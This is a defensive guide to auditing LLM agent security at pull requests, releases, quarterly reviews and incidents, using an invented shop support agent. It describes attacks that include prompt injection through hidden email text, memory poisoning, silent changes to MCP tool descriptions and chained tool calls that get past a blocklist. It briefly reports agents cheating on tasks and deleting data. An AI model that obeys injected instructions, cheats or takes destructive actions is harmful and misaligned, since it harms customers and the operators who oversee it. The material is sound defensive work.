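# Security audit schedules for LLM agent systems: pull requests, releases, quarterly reviews and incidents

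## What a security audit of an LLM agent covers and when it happens

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools. The model reads a request and names a tool, the surrounding code runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task ends. A security audit of an agent is a structured check of this whole system against stated security requirements, and it produces evidence and findings. It makes sense to run an audit when a developer proposes a change, when a new version is about to go live, at the end of a quarter, and when something has gone wrong.

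### The parts of an agent system

Besides the model, an agent system includes prompts (the developer's standing instructions), tools, memory, permissions and the code that connects them, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. The harness controls which tools the model sees, what carries over from one conversation to the next, and which of the model's proposed actions go ahead. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a separate program, the MCP server, lists tools with a plain-language description of each. The model reads these descriptions to choose a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution, because calling a tool runs whatever code implements it.

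In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200. The lookup and refund tools run on the shop's own MCP server. A third tool, which tracks parcels, runs on a delivery company's server.

The shop keeps its code, prompts and tool settings in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which colleagues can review before the change enters the main version. A continuous integration (CI) system then builds the changed version and tests it automatically. On the code-hosting service GitHub, administrators can make some of these tests required checks. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must come back "successful, skipped, or neutral" before the change goes in, so a skipped security check satisfies the rule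 as well as a passed one. A required check that never starts, however, blocks the change. In an example from GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a test runs only when files in one folder change, so a pull request that changes only other files stays blocked. Once enough changes are in, the shop releases a new version to customers.

The model's supplier can update it, and the delivery company can rewrite its tracking tool, without anyone at the shop opening a pull request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises continuing evaluation because model updates, new prompts and new tools can each introduce a new security problem.

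### How text turns into actions

Prompt injection is the attack that most sets agents apart from ordinary software. The developer's instructions and a customer's email reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which part carries authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the data never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and wants designers to limit what the model can do when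 an injection succeeds.

An attack on the shop requires four steps. The attacker sends an email with instructions in invisible text. The harness pastes the email into the prompt. The model treats the instructions as part of its task and produces a refund request. The harness then carries out the request with the shop's credentials. The attacker never needs access to the shop's servers.

Attackers already send emails of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which each message carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. The attackers hid the instructions using methods such as HTML comments, invisible text and zero-width characters. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction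 for the assistant to add a fake priority action to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

David C relays a design rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. A shop would not give a stranger access to its refund tool, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have access either. The support agent breaks this rule by design, because its whole job is to read strangers' emails and pay refunds. An auditor therefore has to closely examine the limits that ordinary code places on the refund tool.

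### What an audit is not

Runtime monitoring continuously records the live system's model inputs and outputs, tool calls and errors, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. David C recommends watching especially for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right. Monitoring can also catch policy violations that an audit misses, because an auditor sees only a sample of runs and, as AWS notes, the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one request and break policy on the next. But monitoring detects attacks only after they have begun. An audit can find the overly permissive refund credential before anyone tries to use it, and can also check whether the alarms work.

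In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and pursue a goal, such as sending a refund to the wrong card. They follow whatever works, so they are good at finding unexpected weaknesses but may never test most of the requirements that an audit has to check. Many audits include a red-team exercise.

The cheapest substitute for a security audit is to test the model alone by asking it questions without the organization's tools, prompts or permissions attached, but this is a poor substitute.

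### Why testing the model alone says little

Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the safety benchmarks in model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, run through direct calls to the model. They mostly measure whether the model refuses in words. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests in plain chat and with tools attached. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were attached, depending on the model. The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it is, because the model called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. Some of the gap between chat and tool results may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools.

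The same experiment gives a reason to audit prompts. Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions cut Gemma 3 27B's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had earlier reported the mismatch within a single response, where the text refused a request and the tool call carried it out. It found 219 such cases across six models even with safety instructions in the prompt.

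The harness matters at least as much. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 128 test cases, each pairing an innocent task with a malicious instruction in a file, message or setting that the agent would encounter during the task. Each case was run three times on each of 14 combinations of model and harness. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack achieves its stated effect. For the model GLM-5.2, it was 54.7% in the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The safest model also varied by harness. Of those tested, GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot, and MiniMax M3 was the safest on the other two. GPT-5.4 scored the runs, and its judgments of attack success agreed with fixed rules in 89.7% of a 360-run sample. Scoring errors on that scale are too small to explain the fourfold gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

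Bai and colleagues also found that 59% of runs on OpenClaw completed the user's task but were unsafe, so ordinary functional tests would have passed. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw flagged a concrete risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 31.2%. An auditor who reads only the agent's replies will miss these successful attacks, so the record of tool calls and changed settings is better evidence.

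Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, found a smaller effect. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot, and with 120 test cases chance could account for a good part of that difference. For malicious emails, the shop's main worry, the rate was 45.0% on OpenClaw and 62.5% on Nanobot. Nanobot was the safer harness in the tests by Bai and colleagues but the less safe one here, which suggests that a harness should not be certified on its own either. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It left the models unchanged and used an automated search to build new harnesses around them. Across fifteen pairings of model and field of use, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 40.4% to 7.4%, while useful work fell by 3.3 points.

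Other evidence suggests that a model may well behave much the same on average once it is part of an agent. Gringras ran six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, with 60,112 scored answers in all. Two of the three scaffolds changed the pooled results by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into pieces for several model calls, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Individual models sometimes changed much more. On the same flattery questions, the question-splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. None of these benchmarks included an attacker planting instructions, so the attack results are the relevant ones for an agent that reads strangers' emails and pays out money. Those results hold only for the configuration that produced them.

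### Kinds of risk, and four flaws to follow

An auditor needs a list of what can go wrong. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 after working with more than 100 experts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, links six of the ten risks to named incidents. The definitions below follow Sotiropoulos's (2026) slides, *Agentic Security*.

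| Risk | What goes wrong | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text steers the agent toward an attacker's aim | EchoLeak: an email made Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain | An outside tool, prompt or server alters the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
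| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory shapes later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One false signal sets off a chain of automated actions | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve harm | None |
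| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit: an agent deleted a production database |

The shop's agent has four flaws, invented like the shop itself.

- The lookup function is unsafe. It pastes the order number straight into a database query, so a specially written "order number" can pull up other customers' records. This is SQL injection, which is far older than agents and reaches the OWASP list only by way of tool misuse.
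- The refund permission is too broad. The $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, and the credential behind the tool can refund any sum on any order (ASI03).
- An injection path runs through several steps. Hidden text in an email says that the customer has changed cards. The agent copies this into its notes on the customer. A week later it reads the note as settled fact and sends a refund to the attacker's card (ASI01 and ASI06).
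- The tracking tool changes after release. The delivery company's server starts sending a new description, which asks for the customer's address and order history with every query, and the agent supplies them (ASI04).

No single kind of check finds all of these flaws. A scanner that compares code with known bad patterns can find the unsafe lookup function, but it will probably miss the path through the notes, where every piece of code does what its programmer intended. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* likewise says that a rule that looks for missing input validation does not catch a tool parameter that an attacker manipulates through a prompt injection. Chains like the one through the notes also turn up in real shops, as in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*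 (2026). The tracking tool poses a different problem because nothing was wrong with it on release day. A draft of the Model Context Protocol expressly allows a server's set of tools to change over time.

### The four layers

Security audits of LLM agents usually combine quick checks that run all the time with more intensive ones that run occasionally. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* pairs automated scanning, on each deployment and on a schedule, with regular red-team exercises, in which people attack the agent. Its list of common mistakes includes running a generic application test with no agent-specific attacks, holding a red-team exercise only at first deployment, and failing to track findings until they are fixed. AWS ties the interval to the risk level of each deployment and doesn't specify a number of weeks or months. It rates the risk of skipping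 these assessments as medium and the risk of skipping scanning during development as high.

The table sets out the four layers. The durations are rough estimates for a system about the size of the shop's.

| | Pull request | Release | Quarter | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proposed change to code, prompts or settings | A new version about to go live | The calendar | A breach or a near miss |
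| Who does the work | Automated checks in CI | The team's own security staff | Outside reviewers, who rotate | Incident responders and developers |
| Typical duration | Minutes | Hours to a few days | One to several weeks | Days to weeks |
| Depth | Narrow: the change and what it touches | Broad: every requirement, on the assembled system | Deep: design, new attacks, chains of steps | Very deep on one path, little elsewhere |
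| Output | Pass or fail, with comments on the change | A completed checklist with evidence | A report with ranked findings | A cause, a repair and new checks |
| Power to block a release | Direct, if the check is compulsory | Direct: no approval, no release | Indirect: the system is already live, but a serious finding can hold up the next version | Can suspend the agent; the new checks block later changes |

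Automation in the pull-request layer is almost unavoidable. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* puts the output of a single coding agent at dozens of pull requests in an afternoon, more than a security team could read carefully. In the quarterly layer, outside reviewers have time to trace the path through the customer notes, but a flaw introduced the day after they leave can stay live for about three months unless another layer finds it.

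No single standard appears to prescribe all four layers. The two AWS practices cover pull requests, deployments and regular human exercises, but neither includes rotating outsiders or an audit after an incident. Other sources supply other parts of the schedule, such as OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) for the release checklist and the certification scheme AIUC-1 for quarterly testing. A team that wants the full schedule has to assemble it and choose most of the intervals itself.

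## Which changes should trigger an audit

The shop needs both calendar triggers, which start an audit on a set date, and event triggers, which start one when something changes. Calendar triggers are easy to plan and budget for, but they don't respond to changes between those dates. Event triggers do, but only if somebody notices the change.

### What each kind of trigger misses

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* argues against relying on scheduled testing because, if code changes weekly and is tested quarterly, most of the application goes untested most of the time. With weekly releases, about twelve new versions follow the tested one before the next test, and a flaw introduced at a random point in the quarter waits about six weeks on average for that test. AWS's claim is a little strong for ordinary software, because a weekly release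 leaves most of the code unchanged and earlier test results still apply to that code. The claim is more accurate for an agent, where one new sentence in the prompt can affect every tool call.

AWS names four changes that should start a security check on an agent:

- an edit to the system prompt
- a new tool
- a change in permission scopes (what the agent's credentials allow)
- a change in orchestration (how several agents divide and pass on work)

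Code scanners tend to miss the effects of all four. If a developer deletes the sentence about the $200 refund limit from the shop's prompt, the refund tool's code doesn't change, so a code scanner has nothing to flag. AWS also uses the page to promote its own on-demand testing product, but the argument holds whichever tool runs the tests.

Event triggers also miss some problems. The shop's refund credential has been too broad since launch, but no event will draw attention to it because nobody has changed it. Triggers can also miss small changes that add up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, includes an attack in which a tool gradually turns malicious through edits that each look harmless. A review of the whole system on a fixed date might find both kinds of problem.

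### What counts as a material change

A material change is one large enough to make an earlier audit result unreliable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification for agents, has written a longer list of such changes than AWS's. AIUC submitted the list in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list was therefore written with banks and insurers in mind, but little in it is specific to finance.

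AIUC's *Response to Consultation* has ten groups of changes. Six concern the agent's own parts:

- the model, its version, supplier, fine-tuning and safety settings
- prompts, policies, routing, retrieval sources and guardrails
- data sources, including how sensitive the data is
- tools, connected systems, code execution and outside communications
- credentials, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds
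- memory, autonomy and delegation to other agents

Two more groups cover the agent's surroundings. One is monitoring, logging, recovery and human oversight, and the other is hosting, the supply chain and critical outside suppliers. In the last two groups, the agent may not have changed. One covers changes in its scale, customers, geography or intended use, and the other covers a new threat, an incident, a near miss, a drop in performance or a newly discovered capability. For example, if the shop opens its support agent to wholesale buyers with $20,000 orders, the code stays the same, but a successful attack on the refund tool costs far more.

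AIUC narrows the list to material changes, which are those that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, an earlier audit conclusion or the approved operating envelope. The operating envelope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools, limits and approvals within which the organization has agreed to run the system. Fixing a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting would not be material. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $1,000 changes the envelope, so before the higher limit takes effect, AIUC would have the shop reconsider its decision to deploy.

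Most material changes call for a targeted reassessment rather than a full audit. AIUC wants the organization to map each change to the risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals it affects, and then reassess only those. It generally prefers this approach "where the unaffected boundary can be demonstrated".

That condition is harder to meet for an agent than for ordinary software. If the shop adds a tool that checks stock levels, a developer can show that the refund code is unchanged. But the new tool's description goes into the prompt the model uses to decide on refunds, and nobody can show by reading code that those decisions will stay the same. The shop can skip the code review of the refund tool, but it should still rerun its refund attack tests.

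AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It issues the AIUC-1 certificate and runs the quarterly tests for it. A long list of audit triggers serves that interest, although the preference for targeted work goes against it.

Two older-style rules rely more on scheduled assessments. HITRUST, which certifies organizations' security programmes, requires a security assessment of an AI system before the organization deploys a new model, before it deploys new or significantly modified infrastructure (such as a move to another cloud platform), and at least once a year. It does not list changes to prompts, tools or permissions as triggers. On a plain reading, the shop could raise its refund limit and add three tools in February without needing an assessment until the yearly one.

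The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also sets a minimum of one independent assessment a year. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe a second control, which calls for independent assessments in response to significant changes or emerging risks, such as new model deployments, regulatory updates and security incidents. That control could cover the shop's February changes, but only if someone at the shop decides that they are significant. AIUC's list is the better starting point for a team writing its own rule, with the yearly assessment as a minimum.

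### Changes that no pull request shows

These rules work only if the organization knows about the change. At least four kinds of change can reach the shop's agent without a pull request.

**A remote tool changes.** An MCP client usually asks for approval once, when someone first connects the tool. *ETDI* (2025) explains that a later change goes unnoticed because standard clients do not fetch and verify the full definition again on each call, and ask for new approval only if the tool's name or version changes. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps the label "v1.0" while its owner adds code that searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads them.

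*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. These made up about 17% of the whole registry. The study also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name, though Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. A scan of 14,353 servers' code found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but the scanner could not have detected disguised ones.

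Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change, with 11.9% of server records changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's covers up to eleven months and includes only servers that had published more than once.

Neither study observed the tool descriptions that a live server sends to the model, which matter most to the shop, and the registry does not record them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes closer because it compared the tools themselves across versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Most of these changes were probably ordinary maintenance, but a change made for good reasons can still invalidate an audit.

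**The supplier updates the model.** A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the model name in the shop's code may point to a newer model next month. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives an idea of how much can depend on the choice of model. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

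*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs), but they can hardly explain the large gap between Neon and Flash. A team that switches from one Google model to another because it trusts the brand could get an agent that behaves very differently.

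These figures measure cheating on tasks, which need not go together with security flaws. Gray Swan tests prompt injection separately, and the models rank differently there. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives the success rates over 15 different attacks: 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's Gemini 4 models were behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating but among the strongest against injection. The tracker also compares separate models, so it doesn't show how far a silent update to one model would shift its behaviour. Still, it gives the shop good reason to treat a change of model as material until tests on its own system suggest otherwise.

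**New data enters memory or retrieval.** The support agent writes notes on customers all day, and each note can influence a later refund. The agent needs to keep adding notes, and auditing every one is impractical, so the shop can treat a change in who or what may write them as material and check a sample of the notes on a schedule. Connecting a new source, such as public product reviews, is a material change in itself because it lets strangers put text in front of the model.

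**Someone invents a new attack.** The agent hasn't changed since it passed its audit, but the auditors' set of attacks is now out of date. The trigger has to come from outside, through security advisories, published research or a supplier's warning, so someone at the company needs to be assigned to read them.

### Pinning, hashing and scheduled re-runs

Pinning a component means fixing it to a recorded version so that any change becomes visible. It can turn many of these silent changes into events that trigger an audit. For the shop, this takes five steps.

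1. **List the components.** The inventory has a row for the model, the harness, each prompt, tool, credential and source of data, and the memory store. Each row names an owner and the version that the last audit covered. Without this list, nobody can tell which parts lack a pin.

2. **Fix whatever the shop controls.** The code names an exact version of each software package, together with its digest, a fingerprint of the package's contents. It also names a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and the host of each remote server. Kraishan recommends pinning hosts and package digests because a familiar name alone guarantees neither.

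3. **Fingerprint whatever the shop doesn't control.** The harness fetches the tracking tool's name, description and list of inputs, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Changing even one character produces a different string. A person reads the description, approves it and stores its hash in the repository.

4. **Compare before use.** Each time the harness connects to the delivery company's server, it computes the hash again. If the result differs from the stored one, the harness withholds the tool and opens a pull request that shows the old and new descriptions side by side. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends the same rule, with a new request for approval whenever a definition changes under an unchanged name.

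5. **Re-run tests on a schedule.** Once a week, say, the CI system repeats a stored set of attacks and ordinary tool calls against the current system, even if nobody has proposed a change. A worse result than last week's is an event, and someone has to look into it.

The fourth step would stop the shop's tracking-tool flaw at the first connection after the description changed. It would not stop a delivery company from starting to misuse the order numbers it already receives if the company left the description unchanged. Replaying calls can reveal some changes that don't alter a tool's description or recorded version, but only if they affect the tool's answers. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same calls to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different responses, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

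Both methods raise false alarms. Three of the ten drifting tools in the *ProbeID* experiment's raw count came from the measuring setup. Bharti first counted 781 outdated descriptions, but 34 of them differed only because one program had stripped blank spaces before hashing and another had not. The shop should therefore put each description into one standard form before hashing it, but that form should keep invisible characters because attackers use them to hide instructions.

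Re-checking a description only when its hash changes takes little work, even at a large scale. For a registry of about 19,000 servers, Bharti estimates that this would mean about 39 checks a day, compared with about 2,700 a day if every description were re-checked weekly. Bharti still recommends an occasional full sweep, and warns against reducing the work further by watching only the servers that change most. A watch list of the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the already-listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any earlier change to rank them by. The shop has only three tools, so it can check them all.

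### Routing the shop's changes

Once a team notices a change, it has to decide which audit layer should cover it. The table gives one reasonable set of rules. The third column matters because a change that nobody notices is never assigned to a layer.

| Change | Layer | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rewrites the order lookup's database query | Pull request | The pull request itself |
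| A developer rewords the agent's standing instructions | Pull request, with the refund attack tests | The pull request itself |
| The delivery company edits its tool description | Pull request; the tool stays off until someone approves the new text | A hash that no longer matches |
| The model or harness moves to a new version | Release | A version pin, a supplier's notice or a worse weekly re-run |
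| The refund limit rises, or the agent gains a tool that changes delivery addresses | Release | A pull request, or an alert on changes to credentials |
| The agent starts reading public product reviews | Release | The component inventory |
| The shop opens the agent to wholesale buyers | Quarter, brought forward to before the launch | The business team has to report it |
| Three months of small edits pile up | Quarter | The calendar |
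| Researchers publish a new attack | Pull request, if the shop can add a working example to its tests; otherwise quarter | Security advisories |
| The agent pays a refund to the wrong card, or nearly does | Incident | A complaint or an alarm |

Changes in the tool-description row may need a second step. Approval takes a minute if the new text only corrects a typo. If the text asks for customers' addresses, the change gives an outside company new data, so the shop should send it through the release layer. A new harness version gets the full release checklist because the tests by Bai and colleagues showed how much depends on the harness.

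### When everything counts as material

A team could read AIUC's list literally and conclude that almost every pull request is material, because most changes to an agent touch a prompt, a tool, a data source or a permission. If each one requires the full release checklist, a team whose coding agents open pull requests all day can't complete it every time. To avoid this work, developers will start to describe changes as minor, combine many into one pull request, or approve the forms unread. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with agents.

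Harmless alerts have the same effect. If nearly all hash mismatches come from routine maintenance, as Kraishan's results suggest, the person who reviews them will get into the habit of approving them and will approve a malicious edit too.

A rule can also be so narrow that it never applies, which is a risk if audits wait for a "new model" or "significantly modified infrastructure". A workable rule would probably require quick automatic checks on every change and reserve the more demanding layers for changes that meet a few clear criteria. A change would go to the release layer if it lets the agent take a new action, move more money or see more sensitive data, if it lets a new group of strangers supply text that the agent reads, or if it alters the model or the harness.

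Developers should compare the system with the version that last passed an audit, not with last week's version. Otherwise, small changes can add up to a large one without any of them prompting a "yes" to any of the four questions. When developers answer "no" to all four, they can write one sentence explaining why. The quarterly reviewers can then check a random twenty of these sentences for accuracy.

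## Automated code and configuration checks on every pull request

The quickest automatic checks on a pull request are static checks, which read code and configuration without running the agent. General-purpose scanners such as Semgrep and Bandit search any program for known dangerous patterns, but they have few rules for prompts, tools or MCP settings. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that adds 57 such rules, covering all ten OWASP risks.

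### How Agent Audit scans a change

Agent Audit runs four scanners in parallel:

- The **Python scanner** parses the agent's code and follows untrusted data through it.
- The **secret scanner** searches every file for passwords and keys.
- The **MCP configuration scanner** reads the settings that list an agent's MCP servers and what each may access.
- The **privilege scanner** looks for excessive rights on the host machine, such as a program that can act as administrator without a password.

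A rule engine merges duplicate findings and gives each one a confidence score. A score of 0.92 or more puts a finding in the block tier, for flaws that need immediate action. Findings from 0.60 to just under 0.92 are warnings, and those from 0.30 to just under 0.60 are for information only. The tool hides anything lower as a likely false alarm. Zhang, Nian and Zhao set these thresholds by experiment rather than deriving them from a formal model.

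### Tracing the unsafe lookup function

The shop's order lookup might look like this in Python:

```python
@tool
def look_up_order(order_number: str):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{order_number}'"
    return cursor.execute(query)
```

The Python scanner can find the flaw by taint analysis, which checks whether untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. This takes four steps.

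1. **Source.** The scanner marks function parameters and model output as untrusted. Here that means `order_number`.
2. **Data flow.** It builds a graph of where the value goes: into `query`, and from there into `cursor.execute`.
3. **Sanitiser.** It looks for code that makes the value safe, such as a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. This function has none.
4. **Sink.** It searches the graph for a path from the source to a dangerous operation, and finds one at `cursor.execute`, which runs the database command.

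The `@tool` label marks this function as one the model can call, so the finding starts at 0.90 instead of the 0.55 it would get in an ordinary function. That is just short of the block tier, so some further adjustment has to raise it. The sample report on Agent Audit's *agent-audit* repository page puts an almost identical query in the block tier, but with a threshold of 90%. The shop should plant a flaw like this one in a test pull request to see whether the installed version stops it.

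The scoring also has a weak spot in how it treats sanitisers. A sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers 0.90 to 0.18 and hides the finding. This is correct for a parameterised query, but the list of sanitisers also includes `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. A malicious order number is still a string, so checking that it is a string would apparently hide the finding without stopping the attack.

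The other weakness is that the analysis examines each function separately. If a developer moves `cursor.execute` into a shared helper function, no single function contains the whole path. The analysis still treats the helper's parameter as untrusted, but because the helper is an ordinary function, the finding would start at 0.55 and reach the developer only as information.

### Credentials and permissions

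The secret scanner first compares text with more than 40 patterns for keys, tokens and database addresses. It then measures how random each match looks, because real keys look more random than placeholders such as "your-key-here". Finally, it lowers the score of matches in test and example files.

The MCP configuration scanner reads nine settings formats. Its rules cover broad file access, unverified servers, exposed secrets, and missing authentication or sandboxing, among other things. Four more rules cover supply-chain attacks, including hidden instructions in tool descriptions and the drift that hashing also catches. The conference version of *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a settings file that lets an untrusted server write anywhere on the disk. The scanner would flag the shop's lookup server if it had the same setting.

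The shop's overly broad refund permission is harder to find. The scanner would probably detect a refund key pasted into a settings file, but it could not detect that the key is too powerful, because the payment provider stores the key's permissions. Some of Agent Audit's rules check for critical operations without human approval, and one of these might flag the refund tool, though not because of the key's permissions.

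The shop can make the $200 limit checkable by moving the number out of the prompt into a configuration file and having the refund code enforce it. It can then add a custom CI rule that fails any pull request that removes the limit or raises it above $200. The rule takes a few lines, but someone who knows the refund policy has to write it.

General scanners have the same difficulty with any flaw that depends on what the organization intended. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for the agent OpenClaw and tested them on its published flaws. The rules detected 87% of the flaws in which a program follows a file link out of its permitted folder, because the unsafe code has a recognizable form. They detected only 38% to 50% of the incomplete blocklists, because a list with a missing entry looks like a correct one unless you know what belongs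 on it.

### Results on a benchmark

Zhang, Nian and Zhao compared three scanners on 22 code samples with 42 known flaws.

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 32 | 26 (as printed) |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to scan 22,009 lines | 0.87 s | 5.94 s | 0.90 s |

Agent Audit found 95% of the benchmark's 42 flaws (recall), and 87% of its findings were real flaws (precision). The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so the flaws are of the kinds that the scanner's rules cover. Ten of the flaws concern MCP configuration, where Semgrep found none.

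Bandit's row adds up to 37 flaws, not 42, probably because the paper reused a result from an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark. Agent-audit's *Security linting for AI agents*, a page with results from February 2026, reports that Bandit's recall was 29.7% on 19 samples, which matches 11 out of 37 flaws. The paper prints the same percentage for the larger benchmark, where 11 out of 42 would be 26%. The error slightly overstates Bandit's recall but doesn't change the ranking. The speed test probably scanned Agent Audit's own code, since its stated size is exactly the 22,009 lines in the test. Even if another codebase took ten times as long, the scan would still be quick enough for a pull request.

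Precision on a benchmark is a poor predictor of precision on real code. Semgrep raised no false alarms on this benchmark, but when Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 public MCP servers in *Agent Smith in Action*, they could confirm only 27 of its 141 reports. Many of the others flagged dangerous operations that no attacker could reach or misuse.

Agent-specific rules show a similar drop. Zhang, Li and colleagues based their rules on 229 OpenClaw flaws published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 published later. Adding the rules raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and the CodeQL scanner's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous because it counted any finding in a file changed by the fix as a detection. On the current OpenClaw code, each scanner produced about 3,500 or more findings, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers checked were real.

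### Results on real agents, and the problem of reachability

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable test of Agent Audit in *AGENTLENS*. They built a rival tool, AgentLens, which, unlike Agent Audit, also runs the agent. They applied both tools to Langflow, a builder for AI applications, and Aider, a coding agent, and counted the findings that manual inspection confirmed. Agent Audit had none in Langflow and 3 in Aider, while AgentLens had 11 and 8. Agent Audit's false alarms in Langflow included dummy keys in test files, which its secret scanner is supposed to downgrade.

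Lv and colleagues had an interest in the result, chose the settings for both tools, and compared only two agents. Still, the flaws that AgentLens found in Langflow were real, and a developer who relied on Agent Audit alone would have missed them. Running the agent does not guarantee better results either. AgentFuzz, which attacks a running agent with generated messages, found 3 flaws in Langflow but none in Aider.

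Static checks cannot establish whether an attacker's input can reach the flawed code in a running agent (reachability). In ordinary software, functions call each other by name, so a scanner can often follow the calls from a web form to the database. In an agent, the model chooses the next tool at run time, so that choice does not appear in the source code. Permission checks and approval steps may also stop a call that the tool's own code would allow. Static checks therefore report some flaws that nobody can trigger and miss attacks that combine several harmless-looking tools.

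Zha and colleagues describe one such combination, in which an MCP server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as the command to delete files. An attacker uses the first tool to write a script containing the forbidden command, then uses the second to run it. Neither tool's code refers to the other. The researchers confirmed 19 such attacks on 9 of the 100 servers, using a scanner that uses a language model to identify which tools could feed into which. When they ran only the last tool in each chain, none of the 19 attacks worked. The shop's path through the customer notes is also a chain of this kind.

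Unreachable flaws can still be worth fixing. The lookup function might currently receive order numbers only from a web form that checks them first. If a developer later lets the model supply the numbers, the flaw becomes reachable even though the function's code hasn't changed. Writing a parameterised query takes a few minutes, probably less time than proving the function is safe without one.

### Why timing matters

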